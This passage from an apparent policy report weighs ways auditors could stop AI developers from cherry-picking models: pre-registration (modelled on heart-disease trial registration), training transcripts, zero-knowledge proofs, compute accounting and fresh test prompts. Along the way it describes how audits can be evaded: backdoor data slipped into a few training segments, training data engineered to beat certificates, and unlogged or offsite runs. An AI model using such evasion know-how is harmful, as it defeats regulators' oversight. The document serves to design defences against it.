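In *D-Hacking*, Black and colleagues suggest that regulators require firms to record every analysis they run before choosing a model, and to report exploratory analyses separately from those behind the final figures. They also suggest that firms register their fairness tests in advance.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

The best evidence on whether registration changes results comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name in advance the primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had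 been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. Without registration, they could have named the primary outcome afterwards and reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), about the same as the earlier rate.

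Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so comparisons with effective older drugs did not make the later trials harder. Drug companies contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials.

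The change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the fall either. Many early trials looked at blood pressure or the condition of an artery, which a drug may improve without saving lives. But among the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list whose primary outcome was death, a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, about seven of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

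Even so, none of the early trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. Very large trials in general also tend to find no benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

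This evidence applies most directly to the choice of tests in AI audits. Trial registration stops researchers from picking the outcome after they see the results. It doesn't stop a drug company from screening thousands of compounds first, but this does little harm because the trial then tests the chosen compound on new patients. Trials are also hard to hide because they involve many patients and hospitals, while a developer can train an extra model without outsiders noticing. Many major journals refuse to publish unregistered trials, and auditors would need a similar power to reject unregistered models.

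### Do deployed models change too often to register?

Chou and colleagues recommend registration for one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court, where it takes little effort and drug trials provide a precedent. They consider it less suitable for deployed models, which companies update continually and whose objectives can change in ways that are hard to foresee. They recommend dated versions for these models, so that a court or regulator can judge a contested decision by the version that produced it.

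Dated versions of a model work well in individual disputes. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant in March and she complains in September. If the lender has to produce the March model, it can't defend the decision by finding a new model that also rejects her, and it probably didn't know in March that she would complain. Dated versions give less protection in a safety audit because the developer knows roughly what the auditor will test before it chooses a model. They would still let an auditor check whether the model changed after the audit.

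Registration is more practical for frequently updated models than it may seem. A developer can't describe its June model in January, but it can register how it will choose among the candidates. It can also amend the plan, provided it dates each amendment and makes the change before seeing the results that the change affects. The program that starts a training run can file the entry automatically, so registration takes little paperwork even for a credit model that a bank retrains every night. Large language models can take weeks to train, which leaves plenty of time to register a run.

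A more serious difficulty with registration is that developers look at one result before deciding what to try next. A plan loose enough to allow this rules out very little, and a strict plan would soon be out of date. Black and colleagues also concede that registration has important limitations outside experiments. As a compromise, developers could explore freely, as long as they log what they try, and register only the final stage: a short list of runs, one selection rule, and tests they haven't used before. This would deal with lucky scores. It wouldn't stop a developer from finding, while exploring, a recipe that reliably produces a fault the tests miss, but the log would at least show which alternatives the developer had tried.

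Chou and colleagues also suggest that firms commit to versioned, publicly available models with fewer settings to adjust. In their experiments, they had 16 to 144 settings to try for the pretrained model TabPFN, depending on the dataset, while they drew 450 combinations for each of the other model families.

### Recomputing parts of a run

A developer could ignore a registered plan, so the auditor needs evidence that the submitted model came from one of the registered runs. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer hand over a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints saved during training. The auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the training from there on the stated data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues took this method from proof-of-learning, which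 Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model.

Rounding differs between chips, so even an honest segment won't match exactly. The auditor therefore compares the mismatch with the distance the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)]

W₀ and W₁ are the developer's checkpoints before and after the segment, Ŵ is the auditor's result, and the double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If W₁ and Ŵ are each 10 units from W₀ and 0.5 units from each other, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance.

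Repeating every segment would take as much computing as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add a check that covers all the segments with less computing. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint lacks this advantage on the text that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably made the checkpoint up. The new checks used 1% of the text and took 1.3% as much computing as the training. On a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they detected invented checkpoints and a transcript that joined two different runs. The same short-lived advantage appeared in models with up to a billion parameters.

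The low-compute check can't reveal undeclared extra data, because the auditor doesn't know what text to look for. Repeating a segment of the training can reveal it, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so an auditor who repeated two at random would have an 11% chance of including a particular one. A large addition makes the weights change abruptly, which helps the auditor choose a segment, but a modest addition to a few segments would escape notice. The method therefore can't rule out a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a small amount of training data can create.

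It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it trains. This is a serious gap for safety audits because developers use reinforcement learning to shape how language models behave. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to confidential data.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents one for XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. The developer first commits to the data and the model, then proves that running the stated training procedure on that data produces that model.

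The proof avoids repeating the training by checking the finished trees. Each branch of a tree splits the cases by one feature, and the proof shows that every split was the best available. For 100 trees, this took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast network, and the two parties exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes. The proof for a dataset of about 30,000 credit-card customers took 22 minutes. At that speed, a lender that trained 122 models under the stopping rule for less discriminatory models could prove all the runs in about 44 hours.

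Proofs for neural networks require much more computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)*, a survey, explains that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the one before. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier.

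For language models, researchers have made progress on proving LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with three to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would therefore take one chip 34 to 69 hours, which is practical.

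Chang and colleagues needed about 745 chip-hours to pretrain a model with one billion parameters. If proving how the model was pretrained also took 1,000 times as long, one chip would need 85 years. Xia and colleagues point to faster alternatives such as trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can produce evidence of what they ran. But the auditor then has to trust the chip's maker.

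Even a valid proof may certify less than it seems to. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that most existing security definitions for such certificates cover a model's behaviour only on a fixed audit dataset. A developer who engineers the training data can exploit this without breaking the cryptography. In one demonstration, a model certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data was less than 30% accurate on new samples of the same kind. Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions and a protocol that provably satisfies them.

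### The runs that nobody reports

All these methods verify only the run that the developer chose to show. A developer with twenty models could produce a valid proof for each and submit only one. Choi and colleagues' scheme explicitly allows multiple runs. It derives the random seed from the training data and a number the developer picks, so that the developer can "run multiple experiments with different seeds". This is reasonable, since developers need to experiment. But training the other nineteen models doesn't change the submitted one, so evidence about them has to come from somewhere else.

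A complete log of training runs would be one source of evidence. Each entry could include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting a run later would leave a mismatch. This protects existing entries but doesn't force the developer to log every run. To look for unlogged runs, an auditor could compare the log with records kept for other purposes, such as the computing cluster's job schedule, stored checkpoints and cloud invoices.

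The auditor could also account for all the computing the developer used. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed such a system to help governments detect large training runs that break agreed rules. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how those weights were produced. Governments would track the supply of specialised chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The same records could expose an unregistered candidate, because its snapshots would not match any run in the log.

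How well this works depends on how much computing the hidden run needs. If the run takes up 4% of a cluster's time, 75 snapshots at random moments have a 95% chance of catching it. If it takes up 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 snapshots for the same chance. Complete pretraining runs, which change a model's pattern of failures far more than a new post-training seed does, would therefore be the hardest to hide. Post-training reruns would be easier to hide, since each took Chang and colleagues only about 4% as long as pretraining. Choosing among the checkpoints of a single run takes no extra training, so the auditor would have to look for it in the records of which checkpoints the developer tested.

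Employees may know about runs that appear in no log. But choosing the model with the best score is normal work, so they have no reason to report it unless it breaks a rule. A registered plan provides that rule. If the company registered 12 runs and made 30, an employee who knows both numbers can recognise the violation. The employee also needs a safe way to report it, and the auditor must be freer to act on the report than Apollo is under the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

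Inspectors on site can choose which records to examine. They could pick a day at random and ask the staff to explain every large job that ran that day. This would work more reliably than requesting "relevant" records to catch a developer who leaves runs out of the log, though a developer could still evade it by renting computing elsewhere under another name.

Compute accounting offers little protection against selection among small models. Shavit's system deliberately excludes consumer devices, and a developer can train a credit model on a laptop. For these models, auditors need ways to make a search less rewarding even if they never detect it.

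### Making a search less worthwhile

An auditor can test the chosen model on prompts that the developer did not use to choose it. In the main example from the background section, the best of twenty candidates would fail a fresh set of 400 prompts about four times in ten. Hidden prompts become less effective with use, so Black and colleagues suggest keeping several sets.

The developer must commit to a model before the auditor chooses the prompts, just as it must when a beacon draws them. Liang and colleagues' system works in this order and also lets the developer prove the score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on one text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 131 seconds, so 400 texts would take about 15 hours. These timings come from testing the components separately. The score has to be based on the probabilities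 the model assigns, for example to a refusal, so it doesn't directly measure what the model would do in a long conversation.

Auditors can also test the training procedure instead of a single model. The developer would repeat the procedure with seeds chosen by the auditor, who would test every resulting model. In Chang and colleagues' side experiment with three seeds, a developer who submitted only the model that refused the most jailbreaks could claim a refusal rate of 55.6%, but the average for the procedure is 52.1%. That model may really be better than the other two, so an auditor shouldn't fail it because of the difference alone, but could reasonably ask how the developer chose it. For models like these, three post-training reruns take about 90 chip-hours, or 12% of the time needed for pretraining. Reruns won't expose a developer who selected the procedure itself, because every rerun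 would have the same fault.

After release, an auditor can check whether the model behaves as well in use as it did in the audit. Suppose the audit found a violation rate of 1.5% and the true rate is 2.7%. If harmful requests in ordinary use are about as difficult as those in the audit, a sample of 800 would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. Monitoring can also reveal faults that no test covered, if somebody looks for them. Black and colleagues suggest that vendors give customers a simple tool for testing a system's fairness on their own data, so the auditor wouldn't be the only one looking for faults.

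Monitoring discourages selection only if a bad result has consequences for the developer. A company that expects to replace its model within two months may not care what monitoring shows after that. Regulators could therefore apply the consequences to the company's later models. A developer whose released models repeatedly did worse than in their audits would face larger tests and stricter pass marks, much as regulators raise a bank's capital requirement when back-testing shows that its losses exceeded its forecasts too often.
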